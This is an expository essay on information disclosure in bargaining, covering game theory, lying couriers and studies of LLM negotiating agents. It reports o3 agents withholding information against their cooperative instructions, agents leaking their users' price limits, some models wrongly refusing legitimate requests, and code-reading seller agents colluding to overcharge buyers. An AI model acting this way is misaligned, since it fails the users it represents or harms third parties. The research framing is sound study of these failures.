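*Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* contrasts cheap talk, which is one extreme, with models that Grossman and Milgrom introduced in 1981, in which people can withhold information but cannot lie. In these models, even people who would rather say nothing may end up disclosing their information.

Suppose a seller's cost is equally likely to be 0, 20, 40, 60 or 80, and she can prove it with an invoice. The buyer values the good at 100 and offers the midpoint between 100 and his estimate of her cost. The seller therefore wants him to think her cost is high.

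| Costs of the sellers who stay silent | Buyer's estimate | Offer to a silent seller | Who gains by showing an invoice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 20, 40, 60, 80 | 40 | 70 | 60 and 80 |
| 0, 20, 40 | 20 | 60 | 40 |
| 0, 20 | 10 | 55 | 20 |
| 0 | 0 | 50 | Nobody |

If everyone else stays silent, a seller with a cost of 60 can raise the buyer's offer to her from 70 to 80 by showing her invoice. Once the high-cost sellers do this, the buyer infers that a silent seller has a lower cost and offers her less. The seller with the next-highest cost then has a reason to disclose, and this repeats until the buyer infers that a silent seller's cost is 0. This process is called unravelling.

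Here unravelling makes an extra sale possible, because a seller with a cost of 80 would have refused a price of 70. It also moves money between sellers. Those with costs of 0 and 20 would have earned more if no seller could prove its cost, but they can't bring that about by staying silent.

Unravelling can stop early, or never start, for several reasons:

- Proof is expensive. If showing an invoice costs 8, a seller with a cost of 20 stays silent, because disclosure would raise her offer by only 5.
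- Some sellers have no proof. If half have lost their invoices, a silent seller might have a high cost. The buyer's estimate settles at about 31 and his offer at about 66, so sellers with costs of 0 and 20 who have invoices hide them.
- The buyer doesn't draw the inference. If he goes on assuming that silent sellers have an average cost of 40, only those with costs of 60 and 80 gain by disclosing.
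- The speaker doesn't know which belief would help. A buyer who proves that he needs the desk this week may get early delivery or may just face a higher price, so his silence is harder to interpret.
- No proof exists. An invoice can establish what something cost, but there is usually no comparable document for the most a buyer would pay.

### Couriers who lie about their letters

Computer scientists studied negotiating programs that lie long before language models existed. In *Negotiation and Task Sharing Among Autonomous Agents in Cooperative Domains* (1989), Zlotkin and Rosenschein considered agents that could hide some of their tasks when agreeing how to share the work. They found in *Incomplete Information and Deception in Multi-Agent Negotiation* (1991) that lying could also benefit agents rearranging blocks. Their book *Rules of Encounter* (1994) and *Mechanism design for automated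 negotiation, and its application to task oriented domains* (1996) set out rules that can remove the incentive to lie.

One of their standard settings is a delivery round. Suppose two couriers each have a letter for a near house, 1 km east of the depot, and another for a far house, 2 km west. Each would travel 6 km alone, including the return to the depot. They can exchange letters before leaving, and they choose the division that maximises the product of the distances they save. If two divisions tie, they toss a coin.

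If both are honest, one goes to the near house and saves 4 km, while the other goes to the far house and saves 2 km. Each saves 3 km on average. If the first courier hides her letter for the near house, her round seems to be only 4 km, so she would apparently gain nothing by visiting the far house. The only division that benefits both then sends her to the near house, where she also delivers the hidden letter, so she saves 4 km every time.

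She can get the same result by inventing a letter for a house 3 km beyond the near one. The second courier won't go there, because the trip would be 8 km, longer than his whole round. The first courier therefore gets the eastern side, delivers the real letters to the near house and turns back.

The second courier now saves 2 km instead of an average of 3, but the couriers still save 6 km between them, so one lie only shifts savings to the liar. But if both hide their letters for the near house, they never discover that they have a delivery in common. Both travel there, and their total saving falls to 4 km.

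Zlotkin and Rosenschein show that a different rule removes the gain. The couriers draw lots, and the loser delivers all the letters instead of the two dividing them. They set the odds so that each courier's expected saving in distance, calculated from the declared letters, is the same.

| What the first courier declares | Her saving if they divide the letters | Her saving if one courier does everything |
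|---|---|---|
| The truth | 3 km | 3 km |
| Hides the letter for the near house | 4 km | 2.7 km |
| Invents a letter beyond the near house | 4 km | 1.5 km |

With the lottery, hiding the letter cuts her chance of doing the round from one-half to one-third, but if the second courier does the round, she still has to deliver the hidden letter herself. Inventing a letter raises her chance of doing the round to three-quarters, and if the second courier does it instead, he will ask her for a letter that doesn't exist.

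Whether the lottery removes every useful lie depends on how the costs of tasks combine. In the simplest class, such as sending faxes at a fixed price per number, two lists together cost the sum of their separate costs minus the cost of any overlap. In a broader class, which includes database queries and deliveries on a map without loops, adding a task to a list never raises the cost by more than adding it to part of that list would. Deliveries on a map with loops may satisfy only a weaker condition, that combining two lists never costs more than doing them separately.

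The next table shows which lies can benefit the liar. A phantom is an invented task that the liar cannot produce, and a decoy is an invented task that she can produce, for example by writing a letter on the spot.

| Tasks | Divide the tasks outright | Draw lots for the two shares | Draw lots for the whole job |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deliveries on any map | Hiding, phantoms, decoys | Hiding, decoys | Decoys |
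| Deliveries without loops, database queries | Hiding, phantoms, decoys | Hiding | None |
| Faxes | Hiding | Hiding | None |

On maps with loops, the lotteries deter phantoms only if a courier caught lying faces a large enough penalty. Decoys are harder to deter, because a courier who knows only that her round is longer than the other's can add one on her existing route, which may help her and will never hurt her. In one example, the decoy raises her expected saving from 1.5 to 1.72.

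These results cover two agents whose agreements are binding and who settle on the product-maximising deal. The lottery also suits only agents that don't mind the risk of doing all the work. Price negotiations are harder in that a buyer's valuation may be known only to him, whereas the couriers can calculate each other's costs from a list of letters and a shared map.

### Withholding with nothing to gain

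If agents lie only when they benefit from it, they should share freely when they have nothing to gain by withholding. *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (Yadav, Black and Sourbut, 2026) tested this with groups of ten agents running the same model. The agents held different pieces of information from a pool of 100, and each agent always had two tasks, each requiring four pieces. A public directory showed who held what. Over 20 rounds, agents could request pieces, send copies and submit finished tasks, all without cost or limit.

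An agent's own revenue came only from the tasks it submitted, so helping others didn't change it. But all agents had instructions to cooperate and maximise the group's revenue. A simple program completed an average of 204 tasks by requesting every missing piece, answering every request and immediately submitting tasks.

Yadav and colleagues automated one side of the exchange at a time to find out why groups fell short of this ceiling. When requests were automated, the agents mainly had to answer them. When answers were automated, the agents only had to request what they needed and submit their tasks. The table shows completed tasks as a share of the ceiling.

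| Model | Nothing automated | Requests automated | Answers automated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 78.9% | 99.1% | 89.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 64.7% | 90.7% | 80.3% |
| o3-mini | 50.4% | 17.2% | 92.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 45.8% | 70.5% | 75.5% |
| GPT-5 mini | 38.6% | 18.6% | 95.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 30.5% | 86.4% | 25.6% |
| o3 | 16.9% | 15.2% | 94.9% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 5.8% | 30.1% | 14.4% |

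The o3 agents could do the work when they received the information, but they did not reliably send it to each other. The Gemini 2.5 Flash agents answered requests well but were poor at asking for pieces of information and finishing tasks. Yadav and colleagues call o3's problem a cooperation failure and Gemini's a competence failure.

This division is less clear for o3-mini. In the ordinary game, it answered 94.6% of requests truthfully, yet automating the requests cut its output by about two-thirds. An agent that refused to share would have done badly in both conditions. Perhaps o3-mini shared more readily when it was also sending requests of its own, or handled so many automatic requests poorly.

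The agents' private reasoning supports the diagnosis for o3. It wrote about withholding information or using it as leverage in 39.3% of its notes, while Gemini 2.5 Pro and Sonnet 4 never did. One o3 agent called some information "a great bargaining chip", although it had nothing to bargain for. A model's written reasoning may not be the cause of its actions, but o3's reasoning matches its behavior here.

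Yadav and colleagues then tried three remedies. The first was an explicit protocol: request what you need, send what others request and submit immediately. It roughly doubled GPT-5 mini's output and raised o3's by 83%. The protocol covers sending as well as requesting, so these gains could come from better cooperation, better competence or both.

The second was a bonus of $1,000 for each piece sent, compared with $10,000 for a completed task. This nearly tripled o3's output, but only to about half of the ceiling. It had little effect on the Gemini models and slightly reduced Sonnet 4's output.

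The third hid the other agents' revenues, public system messages and each agent's own earlier thoughts. GPT-4.1 mini's output more than doubled from a very low base, while Sonnet 4's fell by 15%. Yadav and colleagues suggest that hiding revenues makes weaker models less competitive but deprives stronger ones of useful signals. But all three kinds of information were hidden at once, so the effect could also come from the missing messages or thoughts.

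All eight models date from 2025 or earlier, and there seems to be no replication with current ones. The experiment shows that agents can withhold information for no benefit, even when told to cooperate, but it is a poor guide to how often today's models do so.

### Facts that nobody thinks to mention

An agent can also be willing to share a fact but not realise that nobody else has it. Psychologists study this with "hidden profile" tasks, in which the facts everyone knows favour a wrong answer and the facts that reveal the right one are spread among the group. *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs* (Li, Naito and Shirado, 2025) introduces HiddenBench, a set of 65 such tasks for language models.

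In one task, four agents choose where to evacuate people. All of them know that a bridge leads to one town, a tunnel leads to another, and a mudslide has blocked the walking trails to a hill. Only one agent knows that the river is almost level with the bridge, and only one other knows that a dam upstream is about to release water. The other two know about a supply truck heading for the tunnel and a fire blocking its way. Together, these facts rule out both towns and leave the hill, which people can still reach by road. The agents do not know that they have different information.

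Across 15 models, groups chose correctly only 30.1% of the time after discussion, compared with 80.7% for single agents that had all the facts. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, reached 67.1%. On three of the tasks, human groups also scored lower after discussion (38.5%) than people who had all the facts (60.4%). Larger groups of GPT-4.1 agents benefited less from discussion, which raised accuracy by 34.8 percentage points in groups of three and by 0.6 in groups of seven.

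Li and colleagues tested whether the agents could use the facts once they had them by making each agent share everything it knew in its first message. On 18 tasks, this raised GPT-4.1's accuracy from 3.7% to 92.6% and Gemini 2.5 Flash's from 17.3% to 98.2%. Disclosure was far less effective in Yao and colleagues' resource game, where it recovered only about a quarter of the lost payoff. The HiddenBench agents had no competing rewards, and each task had one right answer.

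Telling agents to disclose was less effective than forcing them to. On the three original tasks, GPT-4.1 groups scored 23.3% with ordinary instructions, 36.7% when told that their information might differ, and 46.7% when told to share everything. Since forced disclosure worked well on the larger set of tasks, the agents told to share everything probably still left out important facts.

A short protocol worked better. For two rounds, each agent shared one or two relevant facts and gave a reason why the leading option might be wrong. The agents then summarised the evidence and voted. On the same 18 tasks, this raised accuracy to 80.0% for GPT-4.1 and 72.7% for Gemini 2.5 Flash, without the agents being told that their information differed. The improvement might be smaller on other tasks, because without the protocol Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 17.3% on these tasks but 55.0% across the full benchmark.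 *Consilience* (2026), which builds on this work, describes existing multi-agent methods as partial solutions.

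## Can goals be disclosed without inviting exploitation?

It is safe to make every agent share what it knows when they all want the same answer, as the HiddenBench groups did. A negotiating agent has to be more careful, because if the other side learns the limit at which it would walk away, they can push it to that limit. An agent that doesn't know the limit can't leak it, but it might accept a price its user would have refused.

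*Project Deal* (2026) describes a marketplace in which 69 Anthropic employees told Claude what they wanted to buy and sell and at what prices. Claude agents then traded for them without consulting them again. One agent advertised for a bike and announced that it had up to $100 to spend. It bought one for $65 from a seller who had asked for $75. The announcement probably did little harm, because everyone had the same $100 budget. In an open market, the same post could have led the seller to hold out for $100, which is $35 more than the buyer paid.

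Anthropic also ran three trial versions of the market. In two of them, each person had an even chance of being represented by the small model Claude Haiku 4.5 instead of Claude Opus 4.5, the company's strongest at the time. Opus sellers got an average of $2.68 more than Haiku sellers for the same item, and Opus buyers paid $2.45 less, in a market where the median price was $12. A broken folding bike went to the same buyer for $65 when Opus sold it and $38 when Haiku did.

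People with the weaker agent, Haiku, didn't seem to notice that they got worse deals. On a scale where 4 means fair to both sides, participants rated Opus deals 4.05 on average and Haiku deals 4.06. Anthropic doesn't report whether Haiku agents did worse because they revealed more. But a user who can't recognise a bad price is unlikely to realise that it came from their agent revealing their limit.

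Telling the agent less also has a drawback. In Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026), agents traded books on behalf of employees after a five-minute chat with each one. When the agents ranked books by how much their users would like them, they ordered 61% of pairs correctly, compared with 50% by chance. Anthropic concluded that the market fell short mostly because agents knew too little about their users.

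### How agents give limits away

In *Faithful Delegates?*, Liu (2026) tested 17 open-weight models in 1,435 negotiations each, over matters such as refunds, medical bills and second-hand sales. Each model had access to the worst terms its user would accept. The models stated this limit to the other side in 2–80% of negotiations, depending on the model.

When agents disclosed their limit, they mostly volunteered it. They disclosed it only about one percentage point more often to an opponent that probed for the limit or used a pretext to ask for a sensitive fact than to a cooperative one. In one negotiation, an internet provider offered a $140 credit. The agent asked for $165 but threatened that its client would complain to the regulator if she got less than $145, which was her actual limit. The provider paid $145.

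To measure how much an agent can lose by disclosing its limit, Liu programmed the opponent to offer exactly that limit and refuse to move. A simple rule-based agent that normally captured 70% of the available surplus got none after adding a sentence that stated its limit. Two language models lost about 30% of the surplus in deals they would have made without disclosing. These are worst-case losses, because few current opponents bargain this hard. Untrained agents in Miceli-Barone and colleagues' study did worse when they knew the other side's limit.

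Teaching agents to keep quiet can make them less useful. Li and Shi (2026), in *Whose Side Is Your Agent On?*, tested 13 models in conversations where the other party pressed for private facts, such as a car seller's $12,000 minimum. They also checked whether each model still carried out its own user's legitimate requests. Nine models balanced secrecy and helpfulness fairly well, leaking in 12% of conversations and wrongly refusing in 14%. Three others leaked in only 3% but wrongly refused in 67%. Li and Shi tried loyalty rules in the prompt and a training method for smaller models, but each reduced one kind of failure and increased the other.

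An agent can also reveal a limit without stating it. *Behavioral Privacy Leakage in Agentic Negotiation* (Rani, 2026) gives the example of a buyer with a budget of $3,000 who offers $2,600, then $2,850, then $2,950. The shrinking steps suggest a limit near $3,000, even if encryption protects the budget. In simulated negotiations with budgets between $2,000 and $8,000, programs that analyzed the offers estimated the budget to within $300 about 82–83% of the time. Always guessing the middle of the range would have come that close 10% of the time.

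Adding random noise to the offers reduced the programs' success to 33–40%, but it also lowered the share of negotiations that ended in a deal from 97% to 90%. Both sets of figures need some caution. Rani's simulated buyers used a formula that raised their offers to their full budget by the last round, which made them predictable. The guessing programs had trained on offers without noise, so the results probably overstate how well noise protects buyers.

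### Revealing a goal only to those who reveal theirs

A buyer could disclose his limit more safely if his agent revealed it only when the seller's agent was certain to reveal the seller's limit and then charge a reasonable price. This is possible in theory if the agents can read each other's programs.

The idea builds on what the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz called program equilibrium in 2004. Suppose Farrell and Rabin's two business partners, each tempted to slack while the other works, delegate the choice to programs that can read each other's code. If both submit the program "if the other program is identical to this one, work; otherwise, slack", both programs work. A partner who submitted anything else would face a slacker and earn at most 6 instead of 7, so neither has a reason to switch. *Conditional strategy equilibrium* (2021) traces such conditional commitments back to Schelling's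 essay on bargaining.

*Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2023) extends this to players with private information. Each player submits a device that reads the other players' devices, then determines who receives its owner's information and how to act. In the paper's equilibrium, a device discloses only to players who submitted the agreed device, and carries out the agreed plan only if every player submitted it. If one player submits a different device, the others' devices share information among themselves, withhold it from that player and carry out a punishment. No player has to disclose first and hope the others reciprocate, because each device responds to the other devices, not to what their owners have already revealed.

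DiGiovanni and Clifton prove a folk theorem, the usual name for a result that describes all the payoffs self-interested players can sustain. An outcome can be an equilibrium if it meets two conditions:

- Feasibility: some plan of action, which may depend on everybody's private information, produces it.
- Individual rationality: each player, knowing only their own information, expects at least as much as they could get if the others punished them as harshly as possible without revealing anything to them.

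A device can disclose only true information, so players need no extra incentive to report honestly, and Myerson and Satterthwaite's theorem does not apply. In their uniform case, the gains that players must expect in order to report honestly add up to twice what trade creates. If devices reveal the true value and cost and trade at the midpoint whenever trade is worthwhile, a buyer with value *v* expects to gain only *v*²/4, half of what he would need to report honestly without a device. He accepts this because he cannot pretend that his value is lower, and the seller would otherwise refuse to trade. The players' expected gains now add up to exactly what trade creates, so they make every worthwhile deal without a subsidy.

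The theorem guarantees that such an equilibrium exists, but not that the players will choose it. It assumes that they agree on how likely each kind of private information is and that they can coordinate using a shared random signal.

### A country with a weak point

DiGiovanni and Clifton illustrate the device with two countries on the verge of war over territory. This version keeps their structure but uses invented numbers. The territory is worth 100, and war would cost each side 10. Country 2's army has a 25% chance of being strong. A strong army would win with probability 60%, and a weak one with probability 20%. Only country 2 knows whether its army is strong. Fighting is therefore worth 50 to a strong country 2 and 10 to a weak one.

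Country 1 proposes a division, and country 2 accepts it or fights. If country 1 offers 50, country 2 accepts whether it is weak or strong, and country 1 keeps 50. If country 1 offers 10, a weak country 2 accepts but a strong one fights, and country 1 gets 75 on average. Country 1 therefore offers 10 and risks war.

A strong country 2 could prove its strength by letting inspectors in, but the inspectors would also learn which of two sites is its weak point. A sneak attack on that site would raise country 1's payoff by an extra 5 and lower country 2's by another 15. Attacking the wrong site would lower country 1's payoff by more than 5, so country 1 wouldn't attack without the inspection.

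| | Strong country 2 gets | Weak country 2 gets | Country 1 gets on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| No inspection | 50, after a war | 10 | 75 |
| Inspection without conditions | 35 | −5 | 85 |
| Conditional disclosure | 60 | 10 | 77.5 |

Without conditions, a strong country 2 would rather fight than allow the inspection. With conditional devices, it allows the inspection only if country 1's device commits country 1 to give 60 to a strong country 2 and not to attack the weak point. If either country submits a different device, they go back to bargaining without an inspection. Country 1 and a strong country 2 both do better than before, and a weak country 2 does no worse.

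The inspection has to be genuine, because otherwise a weak country 2 would claim to be strong to get 60 instead of 10. Ordinary disclosure might also have prevented the war if country 2 could have proved its strength without exposing the weak point. The conditional device is most useful when the evidence that helps a deal also reveals something the other side could exploit.

### What the parties would need

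A buyer's price limit is harder to verify than the number of tanks a country has. An AI agent could prove what limit its user gave it, for example by showing its instructions, but the user might have entered a false limit to get a better price. The user, rather than the agent, would then be misstating the limit, and some worthwhile deals would still fail.

The agents also have to read each other's commitments. Checking whether their programs are identical is fragile, because two programs that behave the same way might differ by a single character. DiGiovanni and Clifton therefore design a program that simulates the others and cooperates if they disclose and cooperate too. To prevent endless simulations of simulations, it sometimes cooperates unconditionally, and a shared random signal makes all copies do so at the same level of simulation. If the chance of unconditional cooperation is 1%,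 an agent that exploits it by cheating gains at most about 2% of the largest payoff in the game.

But showing an agent's code doesn't prove that this code controls the agent, and the code might contain the private information. DiGiovanni and Clifton suggest keeping the strategy and the private information in separate modules. Alternatively, copies of the agents could inspect each other in a sealed box that deletes its contents if a copy tries to pass on something it shouldn't. DiGiovanni and Clifton acknowledge that current AI systems aren't transparent enough for this. In a neural network, a commitment may be spread across the parameters, where another developer's agent might not be able to recognise it.

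Finally, the devices need compatible plans. Any share between 50 and 70 for a strong country 2 would leave both countries better off than war. But if one device requires 65 and the other requires 60, each treats the other as a violator and a strong country 2 goes to war. Stastny and colleagues studied this disagreement over fairness, which disclosure cannot settle. Developers would have to agree on a plan in advance or build agents that accept several.

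### Mediators and machines that forget

Agents don't need to read each other's code if a mediator collects both their limits and returns only a price or "no deal". But they have to trust the mediator to be neutral and to keep their limits secret. It would also have to ask them for those limits, unlike the mediator that Erdogan and colleagues tested, so Myerson and Satterthwaite's theorem would apply to it.

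Even a mediator that keeps both limits private may reveal one through the price it sets. Suppose it always sets the price halfway between the two limits. A buyer who would pay 100 for the desk and hears that the price is 70 can work out that the seller's limit was 40. The buyer learns this too late to affect the price of the desk, but it could matter if they trade again. A coarser rule, such as choosing from a few fixed prices, would reveal less but might miss some deals.

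Secure hardware can replace a trusted person. *NDAI Agreements* (Stephenson, Miller and colleagues, 2025) considers an inventor who has to explain an idea before an investor will pay for it. Once the investor knows the idea, he can use it without paying, so the inventor keeps quiet. The paper proposes that both sides send agents into a trusted execution environment, a protected part of a processor that outsiders cannot read. The inventor's agent explains the idea in full. If the agents agree, the machine releases the invention and the payment together. Otherwise, it deletes the session.

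Suppose the invention is worth 100 with investment and 40 if the inventor develops it alone. Without protection, she gets 40 and the investor gets nothing. If the hardware is secure and the agents follow the Nash bargaining solution, she reveals the whole idea and sells it for 70, which leaves the investor with 30. A budget cap for the investor's agent and a minimum price for the inventor's agent protect both people against moderate mistakes.

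The hardware can protect a secret only if it isn't worth too much to steal. Stephenson and colleagues suggest splitting the secret among several hardware providers, so that a thief would need several of them to collude. Suppose three have to collude, each has an even chance of exposing the theft, and each faces a $1 million penalty if the theft is detected. They would escape detection only one time in eight, and would then have to share the proceeds. By the researchers' formula, theft is profitable only if the secret is worth more than $21 million. With a single provider, the threshold would be $1 million.

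Cryptography offers alternatives that do not depend on special hardware. With a zero-knowledge proof, a seller can prove that a claim is true without revealing anything else. Stephenson and colleagues object that a buyer may not know which claims to ask about. Someone buying a forklift might ask for proof that it can lift 10,000 pounds and still receive an elephant, because the proof covers only the lifting. Just learning that an invention is possible can also help a competitor. These objections are weaker when the secret is a price limit, since both sides know what to ask. Another option is secure multi-party computation, in which several computers calculate the result together without any one of them seeing all the inputs.

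| Arrangement | Who sees both goals | What the parties must trust |
|---|---|---|
| Mediator | The mediator | That it is neutral and discreet |
| Secure hardware | The agents in the sealed session | The hardware, the program and the deletion |
| Multi-party computation | Nobody, unless enough participants collude | That too few will collude |
| Conditional disclosure | The agents, once their devices match | That the disclosed code is really in control |

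Deletion and encryption keep a limit secret outside the session, but they don't ensure that it was stated truthfully. An investor's agent can examine an invention inside the sealed session but can't check how much someone would be willing to pay, so secure hardware protects better against theft than against bluffing. It also doesn't hide a limit from the other agent during the session. A tough bargainer can still use the limit to demand a price that is worse for whoever disclosed it, and the machine will release the resulting deal.

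The agents also have to recognise when they are safe. In *Security awareness in LLM agents*, Bottazzi and Park (2026) asked ten models to describe an invention to a buyer's agent, and an AI judge scored their disclosure from 0 to 1. The setting was simulated, with no real secure hardware.

| What the seller's agent was told | Average disclosure |
|---|---|
| The environment is not secure | 0.30 |
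| It is secure | 0.45 |
| It is secure, and a check confirms this | 0.47 |
| It is secure, but the check fails | 0.09 |

All ten models disclosed less when the check failed, but they reacted inconsistently when it passed. Claude Sonnet 4.6's score rose from 0.24 to 0.64, while GPT-4o's fell by 0.53. The unsupported claim also increased disclosure on average, which suggests that agents might reveal secrets in an environment that is only said to be secure. However, the claim came in their instructions, and they might be more sceptical if an opponent made it. In an earlier test with the board game Diplomacy, Bottazzi and Park found that models that were promised this kind of confidentiality formed fewer and weaker alliances.

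### Does mutual transparency help on balance?

Researchers in cooperative AI, a field that Dafoe and colleagues set out in a 2020 research agenda, study how AI systems can reach outcomes that benefit everyone involved. DiGiovanni and Clifton argue for transparency between such systems. More capable agents may pursue their own interests more consistently than people do, and rational self-interest can itself cause wars and failed deals. Agents that can prove what they know and what they will do could avoid many of these failures, even without a court or other central authority.

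But some bargainers benefit from secrecy. In the uniform case, trading at the midpoint after full disclosure raises the total gain but leaves buyers with values above about 0.85 and sellers with very low costs worse off than in the split-the-difference game, because they had the most to gain from pretending to be less keen. The folk theorem still allows this outcome because it only requires them to earn more than they would if punished, not more than they earned before.

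Even the option to disclose can leave someone worse off. In the situations *From Design to Disclosure* (2024) analyses, a person who reveals everything can expect an offer just good enough to keep her in the deal. In some equilibria, she does worse than if she had no evidence to disclose. Unravelling also left the low-cost sellers worse off, because their silence revealed their low costs. A right to disclose would protect such people only if they could refuse to disclose without penalty, but conditional devices work by penalising those who refuse.

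Transparency about commitments can also reward whoever commits first. Suppose two agents are dividing 100, and one runs a program that demands 80 whatever the other does. An agent that reads this program before choosing its own can do no better than ask for 20. DiGiovanni and Clifton's model rules this out because the players commit simultaneously. In practice, companies release agents at different times, and a company with an inflexible agent might benefit from publishing its code. An agent that can't read the code is harder to exploit, like Schelling's bargainer who can't receive letters, but both sides may then end up with nothing.

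A player can benefit from revealing a commitment that is not a threat. *Strategic disclosure and epistemic manipulation in extensive games* (2026) gives an example in which a cautious player avoids one option because of its worst possible outcome. To raise its own payoff, the other player selectively but truthfully reveals what it would do if the first player chose that option. This rules out the worst outcome, so the cautious player changes its choice and the other player's payoff rises from 2 to 3.

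People outside the agreement can also suffer. Suppose two sellers each have a desk that cost them 40, and a buyer would pay up to 100 for one. If the sellers compete, the price should fall to about 40. Now suppose their agents can read each other's code and both run the program "if the other program is identical to this one, ask for 100; otherwise, ask for 41". Neither seller gains by undercutting the other, because that would require a different program, and the other seller's program would then ask for 41. The buyer pays 100, and each seller has an even chance of making the sale.

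This is the same kind of program that made the business partners work hard. Both cases count as successful cooperation under the folk theorem because it covers only the payoffs of those who submit devices. Privacy tools can make such collusion harder to detect. *Device-Native Autonomous Agents for Privacy-Preserving Negotiations* (2026) proposes a negotiation system with encrypted limits and audit records, but acknowledges that the system cannot stop parties from making a secret deal elsewhere and then using their agents to create a record that looks legitimate.

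A market operator could try to let buyers' and sellers' agents verify each other's promises while preventing competing sellers' agents from verifying one another's. But if the competing sellers use the same model with similar instructions, their agents may be able to predict one another without seeing one another's code.
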